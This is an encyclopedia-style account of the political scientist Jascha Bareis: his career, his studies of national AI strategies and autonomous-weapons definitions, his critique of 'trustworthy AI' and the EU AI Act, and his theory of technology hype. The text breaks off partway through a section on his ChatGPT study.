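# Jascha Bareis: career and writings on the politics of AI

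## Education, research posts and collaborators

Jascha Bareis is a political scientist who studies how governments, companies and researchers talk about artificial intelligence (AI), and the effects of that talk. He is a senior researcher at the Human-IST Institute of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. He previously worked at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, which awarded him his doctorate in 2025. Tech Policy Press's author page, *Jascha Bareis*, says he draws on science and technology studies and media studies, and lists his current subjects as AI hype, "tech oligarchy" and autonomous weapons. An April 2026 speaker biography in Agor's *Hype literacy* places him at "Universität Freiburg", a name that can refer to either the Swiss university or one in Germany, but the directory page *Human-IST* lists him on the staff of the Swiss university.

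### Two fields and two institutes

Technology assessment (TA) is research on the likely effects of a technology, done to advise parliaments, governments and the public. It began in Western democracies as practical advice to parliaments, and the German Bundestag still has a TA office. The early practitioners presented themselves as neutral experts. Bareis (2025) recounts in *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* that practitioners later opened the work to public participation, and that some now call the earlier neutrality a myth, arguing that facts and values cannot be separated in this kind of advice.

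Science and technology studies (STS) examines how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. Many of its scholars hold that a technology has no fixed meaning apart from the people who build, sell and use it. They hold the same about predictions, since different groups can understand the same prediction differently. Bareis works between STS and policy advice. He reads government papers for the stories in them, as an STS scholar would, and then asks what government advisers should conclude from what he finds.

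His two German institutes are on either side of that line. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of KIT, does TA, often with public money. For instance, *Risks of discrimination by algorithms*, from ITAS, records that the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency funded a study there in 2018 of how automated decisions can discriminate. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), in Berlin, studies how digital technology and society change one another, and its AI work leans towards media research and STS.

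### From Maastricht to Karlsruhe

Bareis studied philosophy, STS and sociology at University College Maastricht from 2012 to 2015, earning a bachelor's degree with honours in liberal arts and sciences. In 2015 he spent an exchange semester at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. ITAS lists economic sociology and Chinese philosophy, culture and history among his subjects there. An older HIIG profile, *Jascha Bareis*, also lists an undated semester at the University of Zagreb. From 2016 to 2019 he studied for a double master's degree in political theory at Goethe University Frankfurt and the Technical University of Darmstadt. The programme covered democratic theory, the history of political thought, and the philosophy and sociology of technology.

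Before turning to AI, Bareis spoke about state surveillance and its effect on the liberal idea of a public sphere, on a student panel at the German Political Science Association's congress in September 2018. He was still a master's student. In October 2018 HIIG began a project on how politics and the media construct AI, with Christian Katzenbach, who then headed a research programme at the institute and is now a professor at the University of Bremen. He and Bareis published a blog post that year on states competing in a "global AI race". The project had no outside funder and started with small preliminary studies of German media coverage and of a few national AI strategies. In *The discursive and political construction of AI*, HIIG justifies the project by arguing that hype deserves serious study even when it has little substance, because the expectations and investments it generates are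 real. This argument already contains much of Bareis's later position.

In Madrid in July 2019, Katzenbach and Bareis presented a first version of their comparison of national strategies, which a journal published two years later. Bareis had therefore begun the research for his best-known paper before he finished his master's degree and before his first listed work at ITAS.

The exact date Bareis joined ITAS is not on record. The institute's biography dates his studies but not his employment. Its list of his publications and talks starts in early 2020, which suggests he arrived around then. He remained an associated researcher at HIIG alongside his post in Karlsruhe, but the dates of that role are also unpublished.

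### Three projects at ITAS

His early work in Karlsruhe was policy advice. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research commissioned a project called GOAL, a German acronym that translates roughly as "governance of and by algorithms". The title covers both the rules that a state makes for algorithms and the ways in which algorithms steer people. The project was running by June 2020, when Bareis and four ITAS colleagues contributed to its summer school. In April 2021 they spoke on risk regulation at its international conference, which moved online because of the pandemic and drew about 80 participants, according to ITM, a law institute in Münster.

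Carsten Orwat was the senior figure in that group of five. He had led the 2018 study of discrimination by algorithms, and he is first author of the group's papers on regulating AI according to risk, published between 2020 and 2024, including a response to the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. Bareis later continued to work on European law with the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier. They wrote a chapter of more than fifty pages on the final text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

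The longest of the three projects was "social trust in learning systems", or GVLS after its German name, which ran from 2020 to 2025. A learning system here is software that adapts to data. ITAS ran the project in-house with its basic funding, not on commission from a ministry, as part of the programme of the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella body of Germany's large research centres. According to ITAS's *Social trust in learning systems*, the project aimed to understand such systems in the particular settings where people use them. Trust was a theme throughout, and Bareis credits the group with insights he used in his own paper on trust in AI. A small Helmholtz-funded offshoot in 2022 dealt with voters' trust in online voting systems.

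Reinhard Heil, who led both GVLS and the voting project, is the colleague Bareis worked with most steadily in Karlsruhe. Their joint work includes introductions to AI for two year groups at a secondary school in Mühlacker. Clemens Ackerl, also on the GVLS team, was writing a dissertation at ITAS on trust in electricity grids run with the help of AI.

Heil, Ackerl and Bareis then moved on together to a project on uncontrollable AI, with Jutta Jahnel as coordinator. It ran in 2024 and 2025, and the Federal Ministry of Education and Research paid for it. The team asked whether AI could escape human control and so pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They planned the work in steps:

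1. a review of the literature, to put the arguments and the stories around them in order;
2. a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views in between;
3. interviews with experts, to check the results and relate them to Germany.

The project was half of a larger one on systemic and existential risks, which was meant to produce assessments and recommendations. ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* gives partly commercial reasons for the project. Looking at the risks early is supposed to help society accept AI, and so help AI succeed economically. Bareis was first author of the literature review, which appeared in *AI and Ethics* in 2026.

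Public money paid for much of the research in which Bareis criticises governments for hyping AI. He seems aware of the irony, since his thesis opens with a remark by the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard that states fund science's heroic image of itself because their own credibility depends on it.

### The doctorate

Bareis defended his dissertation at KIT on 20 March 2025. Andreas Lösch and Marcus Popplow reviewed it. Lösch has written on "vision assessment", the branch of technology assessment that examines guiding images of the future. Bareis draws on that literature but finds it insufficient. The dissertation is cumulative, with a long framing text followed by five separate papers. Two papers concern civilian AI, two concern weapons, and the last sets out a theory of hype.

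Most of the papers have co-authors. Bareis wrote the paper on national strategies with Katzenbach. He does all his work on military topics with Thomas Christian Bächle, who heads HIIG's research programme on the digital society. They have given talks together since 2020 and edited a book, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, in 2025. Bareis also edited a 2023 special issue on technology hype for a German technology assessment journal with Maximilian Roßmann of Maastricht University and Frédérique Bordignon of the École des Ponts ParisTech, and the three wrote its introductory article together. Bareis states in his thesis what he contributed to each paper.

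| Paper | Co-authors | Bareis's share | His part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Talking AI into Being* (2021) | Katzenbach | about 75% | all of the analysis and methods, most of the conceptual framework |
| *The Trustification of AI* (2024) | none | 100% | everything |
| *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, opening chapter (2025) | Bächle | about 65% | three sections alone, half of the remainder |
| *"Autonomous Weapons" as a Geopolitical Signifier* (2022) | Bächle | about 50% | most of the empirical research and the work on military doctrines |
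| *Technology Hypes* (2023) | Roßmann, Bordignon | about 75% | most of the concept, structure and writing |

These are the candidate's own estimates, and nobody can measure contributions to within five percentage points, but they help readers tell whose ideas they are reading. The account of trust is his alone, the work on national strategies and hype is mostly his, and the 2022 comparison of American and Chinese weapons policy is at least as much Bächle's.

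In the framing text, Bareis draws three "hypotheses" from the papers. The word may mislead, because these are general claims based on finished case studies rather than predictions he made in advance to test.

1. What AI can do, and what people take it to be able to do, depends on social expectations and stories as well as on the technology.
2. TA researchers have paid too little attention to the state and to the contradictory demands that it has to meet.
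3. Hype is a neglected concept that researchers need if they are to understand how people use promises about the future.

In his claim about the state, Bareis criticizes his own profession. Many TA researchers think good advice contributes to open debate in which the better argument should prevail, an ideal they take from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Bareis objects that they treat parliament as if it were the whole state. A government also wants to be re-elected and keep the economy growing, and it has to respect the constitution and maintain its military strength. These aims conflict when, for example, it gives AI start-ups free access to user data, which helps the economy but compromises citizens' privacy, which Germany's constitutional court protects as a right to decide over one's own information.

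Bareis follows the sociologist Claus Offe in thinking that governments can manage such conflicts but never solve them. Some of his colleagues in TA expect more from democratic control of business. Bareis doubts that this would remove the pressure, since companies would still have to compete on price with foreign ones. His account plausibly explains why a sound report can reach a minister and change nothing, but it is less helpful to the person writing the next report. One of the thesis's research questions is how TA should respond to governments that act strategically, and his answer is mainly conceptual, that advisers need a better theory of hype.

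### Fribourg, and what the profiles disagree about

The Swiss post overlapped with the end of the doctorate. On 3 March 2025, seventeen days before the defence, Human-IST named Bareis among the new team members in *Official start of the SNSF-funded project 'Performing AI'* (2025), though the notice does not give the first day of his contract. The Swiss National Science Foundation is funding "Performing AI" with 3.6 million Swiss francs from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2029. Researchers from Fribourg, Lausanne, the Zurich University of the Arts and the University of Tokyo are studying AI as a social, political and cultural phenomenon. The Fribourg team handles ethics and governance in AI policy, with methods that include discourse analysis, the close study of how people talk and write about a subject. This work is very close to what Bareis was already doing.

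His research group there is SAIS, led by Anna Jobin, who also leads the Fribourg part of the project. According to Human-IST's *About SAIS*, the group emphasizes the governance of AI and stories about technology. Jobin already had a link to Bareis's earlier circle, having published with Katzenbach in 2023. In 2025, Bareis and a newer collaborator, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, wrote an essay on "hype literacy", the ability to see how people manufacture hype. It appeared in English, German, Spanish and Portuguese versions.

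Some of his online profiles are out of date. ITAS still lists him as a research associate on its German page, *Dr. Jascha Bareis*, but the English version lists him among the alumni. The alumni entry is more credible. Human-IST presented him as a member of SAIS in April 2026, in *Jascha Bareis at the IJF 2026 festival* (2026), and the team for a generative AI project that ITAS started that year included Heil and Ackerl but not Bareis. IAI TV's *Jascha Bareis* still lists him as an associate researcher at HIIG, but HIIG's own profile, *Jascha Bareis, Dr*, calls him a "former associated researcher" and is the more reliable source.

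The date he left Karlsruhe has not been published. ITAS lists him on the team of the uncontrollable-AI project, which ran through 2025, so he may have worked for both institutes for part of that year.

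## How governments talk about civilian and military AI

Bareis studies the futures that governments envision in their papers, mainly through the concept of the "sociotechnical imaginary". Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept in a 2009 study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) quote their definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These futures depend on advances in science and technology and give people a reason to support those advances.

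These conditions exclude an inventor's private dream that no group shares, a slogan that no ministry, law or budget supports, and a plan that officials keep secret. Fear appears mostly as the reverse of the vision, such as fear of what happens to a country that fails to innovate.

An imaginary is a picture of a good society. It can't be tested against events, as a forecast can, or against tasks and deadlines, as a policy plan can. The media scholar Vincent Mosco wrote that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead", and Bareis applies this idea to imaginaries.

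A single government can produce forecasts, plans and an imaginary at once. In 2017 Chinese officials forecast that AI would profoundly change human society, and they also made very precise plans. Bareis and Katzenbach gave an example in their HIIG blog post *Der Wettlauf der Staaten um künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), a target that stabilisers on consumer drones should be accurate to 0.005 degrees by 2020. Both the forecast and the plans drew on an imaginary of an orderly society in which AI would warn officials early of trouble and of shifts in the public mood.

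### Fourteen documents and one storyline

In *Talking AI into Being*, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, Bareis and Katzenbach compared the AI strategies of four countries. They chose documents that a government had labelled as an AI strategy between 2016 and 2020 and that contained at least some policy measures, with an exception for one early text from the Biden administration.

| Country | Documents they read |
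|---|---|
| China | Next Generation AI Development Plan (2017); three-year action plan for the AI industry (2017); white paper on AI standardization (2018) |
| United States | summary of the National Defense Strategy (2018); White House summit on AI for American industry (2018); executive order on American leadership in AI (2019); summary of the Defense Department's AI strategy (2019); text on a national AI research task force (2021) |
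| France | report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani (2018); President Macron's speech at the Collège de France (2018); "AI for Humanity" website (2018) |
| Germany | High-Tech Strategy 2025 (2018); national AI strategy (2018); comments on the EU's white paper on AI (2020) |

The American list omits the three long reports on AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016, though the two had described them in their blog post. The "American" vision in the paper is therefore mostly that of the first Trump administration.

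They first read everything closely, without regard to country, and noted recurring themes. They then grouped the themes into four blocks, which they called inevitability, necessity, uncertainty and leadership. Finally, they asked how the blocks fit together into stories and what national vision each story led to.

Leaders first present AI as inevitable. They describe it either as a break with everything before it or as the next chapter of a proud history. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, placed AI in a line with American oil and American medicine. Both versions make AI seem to arrive by itself and leave out the people who fund, build and sell it. Leaders then present AI as necessary, arguing that other countries are racing ahead and that prosperity and security depend on keeping up. German officials wrote that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow".

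Governments then change their tone and argue that, because nobody knows whether AI will bring growth or mass unemployment, the country needs leaders to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that if AI is an unstoppable force, it is hard to see what is left for a president to decide. The contradiction is useful to politicians, who can cite the threat to justify unpopular decisions and still appear to be in charge.

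The four countries' visions of AI differ considerably. Chinese officials described AI as a means of governing, with an "irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". The Trump administration treated it as a matter of free enterprise and promised to remove barriers to innovation "wherever and whenever we can". Macron offered AI for humanity, with a strong state in charge and €1.5 billion to spend during his term. The German government promoted "AI made in Germany", which meant AI for manufacturing combined with values such as self-determination.

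The paper does not count how often each theme occurs or report a check by a second coder, so readers have to trust its choice of quotations. The shared storyline is the safer finding because it appears in very different kinds of text. The contrasts between countries depend more on which texts were selected, since a president speaking at the Collège de France will sound more philosophical than an adviser addressing an industry summit, whatever their governments intend.

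### Do governments lock themselves in?

Bareis and Katzenbach also argue that these stories affect what happens afterwards. Their argument has four steps:

1. A government publicly proclaims a future with AI.
2. It backs the proclamation with money, rules and new institutions.
3. Investors expect a return, and politicians stake their reputations on results.
4. Changing course becomes costly, and other futures drop out of consideration.

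The argument depends mostly on the third step, which comes from Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study expectations about technology. They describe how an option turns into a promise, then a requirement, and finally a necessity that other people have to support. In the body of the paper, the two authors conclude cautiously that the process "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road" and is anything but linear. In the abstract, they state more firmly that the strategies "yield a performative lock-in function", where "performative" means that a statement helps to bring about what it describes.

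In the paper, Bareis and Katzenbach infer the effect from the texts and from earlier theory. They do not follow any sum from a budget to a laboratory or estimate what withdrawal would have cost. The first two steps have better support. Their 2018 HIIG post has some figures, including $7.4 billion of Pentagon spending on AI, big data and cloud computing, and a $2.1 billion technology park in Beijing. Even so, proposals do not always become commitments. In his speech, Macron took up only two of the four priority sectors that Villani's team had proposed. In the 2019 HIIG interview *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI*, Katzenbach conceded that the papers' effect on policy was "hard to evaluate for now", although he also said that investments and promises create irreversibility.

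By May 2018 the Trump administration had replaced Obama's approach to AI with its own, so a national vision can be easy to abandon. But the commitment to lead the world in AI survived, under Biden as well. If the United States is locked in, it is to AI in general rather than to any particular idea of what AI is for. Even so, the survival of that commitment is weak evidence of lock-in. A government may stay with AI because past spending has made it hard to change course, or because the technology keeps getting better, and strategy papers can't be used to determine which.

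Later research supports the 2021 paper's claim about the storyline more than its claim about lock-in. In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) studied 22 European strategies and found the same urgency, which the strategies create by contrasting fear with hope and then calling for leadership. They also observed three committees working on AI strategies over six months and held three interviews. They concluded that drafters choose this language deliberately and aim it at the public as well as officials. This is better evidence of intent than anything in the 2021 paper, but it is not fully independent, because both projects drew on the same Norwegian research grant. Bucher and colleagues also state that they do not trace causal effects on anyone's behaviour.

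The pattern has shifted somewhat for the largest powers. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, compared American, Chinese and EU documents and expect the race between the United States and China to intensify. They see the EU more as a bystander that wants to lead on norms and standards. This fits the ethical language France and Germany used in 2018 better than it fits the shared storyline that everybody is racing. They also suggest that governments may compete for status, which would give leaders a reason to proclaim AI leadership regardless of what their spending achieves.

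Trump announced a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure in January 2025, but the investors were companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. If spending on that scale makes it hard to turn back, the government's own storytelling may be a small part of the reason.

### Autonomous weapons as a signal

Governments also write their papers on military AI for rival armies. In 2022 Bareis and Bächle compared what American and Chinese officials had published about autonomous weapons, both at home and at the United Nations. They described the term "autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier, meaning that states define it to suit themselves. A state can define such a weapon by the machine's independence, by how much control people keep over it, or by the tasks it performs. It can choose a definition that worries its rivals, flatters its citizens and leaves treaty negotiators with nothing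 definite to regulate.

The US Defense Department defines autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Bareis and Bächle note that this definition covers the Phalanx, an automatic gun in service since the 1980s. Yet a paper for Congress stated that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. It added that some military leaders thought the country might have to develop them if potential adversaries did. This conditional threat is the clearest example of signalling in the comparison.

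China defined autonomous weapons very narrowly. Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament meetings, recorded five characteristics that Chinese diplomats listed in April 2018: lethality, total autonomy, an indiscriminate nature, the ability to evolve by itself, and the impossibility of termination. No army would want a weapon that it cannot switch off, so China would give up nothing by accepting a ban on such weapons.

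According to Bareis and Bächle, both definitions allow weapons development to continue. If the threshold for autonomy is low, new weapons look like a continuation of older ones that nobody objected to. If it is high, autonomous weapons do not exist yet, so there is nothing to ban.

This part of the argument is strong because it relies only on the definitions themselves. The claim that both states do this deliberately has weaker support. For instance, Bareis and his co-author see a tightening of American rhetoric in a later version of the paper for Congress, which replaced "potential U.S. adversaries" with "U.S. competitors". A few words in a paper for legislators are weak evidence for this, and "competitors" is if anything the milder term. They also say little about how rivals received the signals. One American paper from December 2021 mentioned analysts who accused China of "strategic ambiguity",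 which shows that some people had noticed the evasion but not whether it deterred anyone.

In the opening chapter of the 2025 book, its editors, Bächle and Bareis, treat boasts about AI weapons as a tool of psychological warfare and examine the names used for these systems. Israel's army calls one of its targeting systems Habsora, "the gospel", and the Ukrainian developer of another system called it "Uber for artillery". They argue that critics who debate the ethics of killer robots also help shape what the public imagines such weapons to be. Twelve further chapters cover subjects including American air power, Indian public opinion and Japanese debates. *Showcasing power, performing responsibility* (Bächle and Liu, 2025) returns to China and the meanings that its policymakers attach to military AI.

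The editors think the attention is out of proportion to the harm, citing the 48,830 people who died from gunfire in the United States in 2021 and the much larger economic activity around conventional guns. The comparison is loose, because those people did not die on a battlefield and the editors compare the total economic activity around the American gun industry, $80.7 billion, with the world market for military AI, $7.4 billion. It is still fair to say that cheap and "stupid" weapons get less attention than their number of victims would justify.

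### Germany's definition and the talks in Geneva

At the April 2018 UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Germany's delegation gave an unusual definition, stating that "the ability to learn and develop self-awareness constitutes an indispensable attribute" of autonomous functions or weapon systems.

The word "indispensable" makes self-awareness a necessary condition, so under this definition a machine without it is not autonomous, whatever else it can do. The Phalanx finds an incoming missile and fires at it without a further order, but the definition excludes it because it is not aware of itself. The definition would also exclude a drone that used image recognition to choose its own target. No weapon now in service is self-aware, so a treaty built on this definition would not prohibit any existing weapon.

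*Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Dahlmann and Dickow 2019), from the Berlin policy institute SWP, instead uses a functional test of whether a weapon needs human intervention to select and engage a target. The Phalanx and the drone both fall under that definition.

Bächle and Bareis call the German condition absurd. British military doctrine from 2011 also held that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware", according to PAX's *Keeping Control* (2021). In his thesis, Bareis attributes such confusions partly to a poor understanding of AI and partly to strategy, but leaves the motive open. He also quotes Russian diplomats who complained in 2018 of "speculative discussions divorced from reality" because no lethal autonomous weapons were in operation, which was true under the German definition.

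A functional definition also has gaps. Israeli soldiers have reportedly described software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. As long as a person orders the strike, no autonomous weapon is involved under any of these definitions, even though software has done much of the target selection.

The talks have still not produced a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* records the level of support halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026. That was not enough, because the convention's 128 states decide by consensus. The last session ran through the night and broke down shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).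 The states settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that discussions will continue until 2028.

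This outcome fits only part of Bareis and Bächle's 2022 argument. They mentioned the consensus rule but blamed much of the deadlock on shifting definitions. In November 2026, open opposition was enough to block agreement. A clear definition would not have removed any government's veto, though it would have made it harder to evade the issue with vague language.

### A state with conflicting aims

The same governments write humane papers on civilian AI and evasive ones on military AI. In 2018 Germany promised its citizens self-determination through AI and also proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that covered no existing weapon. In his thesis, Bareis explains such combinations by the state's conflicting aims, an idea he takes from Claus Offe. Offe set it out in a 1973 book that divided society into political, economic and normative systems, each with its own logic. Bareis links each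 of a government's aims to AI. Re-election depends on the promise of a "smart" future and the fear of job losses, growth depends on automated industry, and military strength depends on autonomous weapons. The constitution, meanwhile, requires data protection and rules against discrimination.

When a government eases one problem, it creates another. In his example of company access to user data, a government that opens the data helps start-ups but weakens privacy. If it keeps the data closed, it respects the constitution, but companies will complain that foreign rivals are pulling ahead, and slower growth can lose the government votes.

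Macron's 2018 speech shows one way to handle the conflict. He asked for shared datasets in health, transport and farming and promised citizens "the mastery over their own data", without explaining how the two would fit together. On Offe's view, this vagueness is useful to a government because it can maintain both promises until someone has to write the law.

The theory fits almost any result, because it explains opening the data as serving growth and protecting them as serving the constitution, without predicting which a government will choose. To predict that, a researcher would have to study lobbying, coalition bargaining and court cases, which strategy papers barely cover.

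## Trust in AI, European regulation and technology hype

Governments that want both fast growth and strong rights need words that can cover both, and in Europe "trustworthy AI" became such a phrase. Bareis calls this linking of AI to trust "trustification". In a summary for general readers in *Guest Blog*, Bareis (2024) asks whether it makes sense to connect the two at all. He makes the full argument in *The trustification of AI* (2024), the only paper in his thesis that he wrote alone. There he sets out what a person would have to examine to judge whether an AI system deserves trust, but does not try to settle the question himself.

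### Trust and reliability

Reliability, which engineers can measure, is the probability that an item will perform its required function under given conditions for a stated time. Trust, as Bareis uses the word, is a social attitude, a mostly emotional expectation people have of someone else when the outcome is uncertain and they have given up some control. Trustworthiness is whatever gives them good reason for that attitude. It always involves a person who trusts, a party she trusts and a task, so a patient may trust a surgeon to operate on her knee but not to manage her savings.

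The difference between trust and reliability shows when something goes wrong. A driver whose old car breaks down is annoyed but has no reason to feel betrayed. Bareis quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who concluded that people can only trust things that have wills. He takes this as a warning, but not as proof that the idea of trust in AI is confused. He looks for features of people's dealings with AI that go beyond reliability, and groups them into four "bridging pillars".

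One pillar is how AI appears to its users. People treat a chatbot or a care robot as a "quasi-other", something that seems to have feelings and intentions even if it only simulates them. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum scripted his chatbot ELIZA to turn patients' statements into questions, and he was struck by how intimately people responded to such a simple program. People who confide in a machine make themselves vulnerable and may later feel betrayed. The EU's AI Act requires producers to label synthetic content, but Bareis complains that policymakers have hardly discussed which roles AI should play in care, children's education or sexuality.

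Another pillar is the network of people behind the application, from engineers and data workers to the owners of platforms. Users cannot check them all, and Bareis doubts that more disclosure would help much. He cites a German study in which users valued explanations from AI assistants, but barely enough to offset a price of €1.99 a month.

Users therefore depend on regulators, whose rules are another pillar. Bareis again describes a state facing conflicting demands, and adds that systems which are easier to explain cost more and perform less well. If citizens suspect that companies get their way in private negotiations, they may come to distrust the rules and then the technology. The last pillar is the stories that companies and governments tell about AI, which shape what people expect of it. People who were promised too much may feel deceived.

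Only the pillar about quasi-others concerns the machine itself. The other three concern people and institutions, so Jones could accept all three and still deny that anyone trusts a computer. Bareis has shown that trust matters around AI, which is a weaker claim than that people can trust AI itself.

### Is "trustworthy AI" an empty phrase?

Bareis found no definition of trust in the EU's framework. Instead, the Act sets out a procedure in which a provider shows, sometimes through self-assessment, that a high-risk system meets EU requirements. The provider's declaration of conformity then serves as the mark of trustworthiness. Bareis finds this slightly circular, since the rules seem to be trustworthy because the EU made them.

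He also thinks the vagueness is useful to the European Commission. He calls "trustworthy AI" an empty signifier, a term that rival groups can fill with their own meanings. Companies can read it as a call for robust software, while ethicists and lawyers can read it as a promise of ethical and lawful development. This lets both sides support the policy before anyone has said which of them will have to compromise.

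But a law can set standards for trustworthy products without defining trust. The EU's expert group did this in 2019 by asking for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust and adding more detailed requirements such as human oversight and privacy. Airline passengers know little about turbines, yet they can reasonably board because independent inspectors check aircraft and airlines pay for negligence. *On the Establishment of Trust* describes a broad shift from trust between people to trust in institutional and technological arrangements. According to Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, computer scientists often go further and treat trust as a set of system properties that they can formalise and evaluate.

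Bareis accepts much of this in his pillar on regulation, where he writes that users must be able to rely on institutions. He disagrees with the EU over whether its scheme deserves that reliance. The Act has serious penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. However, a provider can decide for itself that a system on the list of sensitive uses poses no significant risk, as long as it documents the decision before selling the system. This is unlikely to reassure users, so his criticism of self-assessment is stronger than his complaint about the missing definition.

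### The value choices inside risk rules

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and leaves low-risk uses such as spam filters largely unregulated. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Orwat, Bareis and colleagues argue that this sorting cannot be purely technical when the risks are to privacy, dignity or equal treatment, because somebody has to decide what these rights mean, how to measure threats to them and how much risk is acceptable. They want these decisions to have democratic backing.

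Common definitions of fairness, for example, can exclude one another. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would fail to repay. A scoring system flags 80% of the future defaulters and 10% of the good payers in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 40 defaulters and 5 good payers, so one flag in nine is wrong. In the second it flags 16 defaulters and 8 good payers, so one flag in three is wrong. An engineer who wants flags to be equally reliable in both groups must accept unequal error rates, unless the system never flags a good payer. Equal error rates and equally reliable flags are both reasonable definitions of fairness, and the engineer can't decide between them by collecting more data.

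In *Searching for Harmonised Rules* (2025), Ruschemeier and Bareis trace the difficulty to the Act's heavy borrowing from product safety law, which deals with damage such as injuries from a faulty lift. A law built on this model can miss violations of rights that cause no such damage. For example, an authority that secretly profiles people by nationality violates their rights even if none of them loses money or falls ill.

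Ruschemeier and Bareis are especially disappointed with Article 27, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. During the negotiations, lawmakers narrowed this requirement to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that score people for credit or for life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to choose whom to hire is running a high-risk system but does not have to make this assessment. They find the choice odd, because public bodies must respect fundamental rights anyway and private companies mostly have no such duty.

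They also object that private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the detailed standards. The law presumes that a system complies if its provider follows those standards, although no parliament has debated them. The two authors accept this arrangement for ordinary product safety, where engineers have long experience, but nobody at EU level has comparable experience of turning fundamental rights into technical standards.

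### Lobbying and what became of the rules

In late 2023 negotiators were still arguing over how the AI Act should treat foundation models, the general models that underlie products such as ChatGPT and that other firms adapt to many tasks. Germany, France and Italy wanted to leave them to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without sanctions. His best argument was that exempting the makers of foundation models would shift the costs of compliance and liability to thousands of smaller companies and public agencies, because a flaw in a model can spread to everything that other firms build on it.

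Bareis gives substantial evidence of lobbying but is not always careful with it. In the trust paper he writes that industry had 86% of the Commission's closed-door meetings on the Act in 2023, or 73 out of 98, which is 74%. The mistake is probably in his count, because *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group he relies on, also gives 86%, for meetings of high-level officials. Lobbying continued in 2025, when Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Finding out what the companies achieved would require comparing drafts of the rules, because these figures only measure their efforts.

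The three governments did not get their way on foundation models. The final Act regulates "general-purpose" models and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. Providers of those models must test them and reduce the risks they find. Bareis wrote in 2024 that industry had got the rights assessment for general-purpose AI watered down to "mere transparency rules", which understates the duties on the largest models. Under the Act's timetable, the rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission could fine providers from August 2026.

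CEN and CENELEC missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for delivering standards for the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 at the latest. The delay strengthens Ruschemeier and Bareis's objection, since late work by private bodies had become a reason to postpone legal duties.

### Hype, forecasts and visions

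Bareis quotes lobbying lines from leaked documents, including a warning that Europe must win the technology race against China or fall back into the Stone Age. Such exaggeration led him to his theory of hype. In the thesis, he describes hype as a way of capturing the future. People he calls "hypers" make bold promises to win followers and investment, which narrows the range of futures that everyone else considers. He credits his 2023 introduction with Roßmann and Bordignon for the idea that hypers exploit uncertainty about the future for their own ends, often by portraying the present as an opportunity that will soon pass.

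Bareis gives his fullest definition of hype in *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of ChatGPT that he first circulated as a preprint. He defines it as a social dynamic that people create by staging and spreading, with much emotion, an "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible" promise of rising value.

Suppose a company sells software that reads X-rays. A forecast gives the share of tumours the software will find by 2030, and anyone can check it then. A vision describes a hospital where doctors have more time for patients, and people can discuss whether they want it. If the public comes to share that vision and institutions support it, it becomes a sociotechnical imaginary. Telling hospital managers that a revolution has begun and that those who do not buy this year will be left behind is hype.

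Bareis argues that hypers are not troubled by the usual criticism of bold predictions, that nobody can know the future, because they profit from that uncertainty. He compares them to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it. Bareis also quotes Frankfurt's remark that a bullshitter does not necessarily get things wrong.

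### ChatGPT and hype literacy

For the ChatGPT study, Bareis read the web pages of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He reconstructs a story in four parts:

1. OpenAI invited users to "Ask me anything", which suggested that the chatbot was a source of knowledge.
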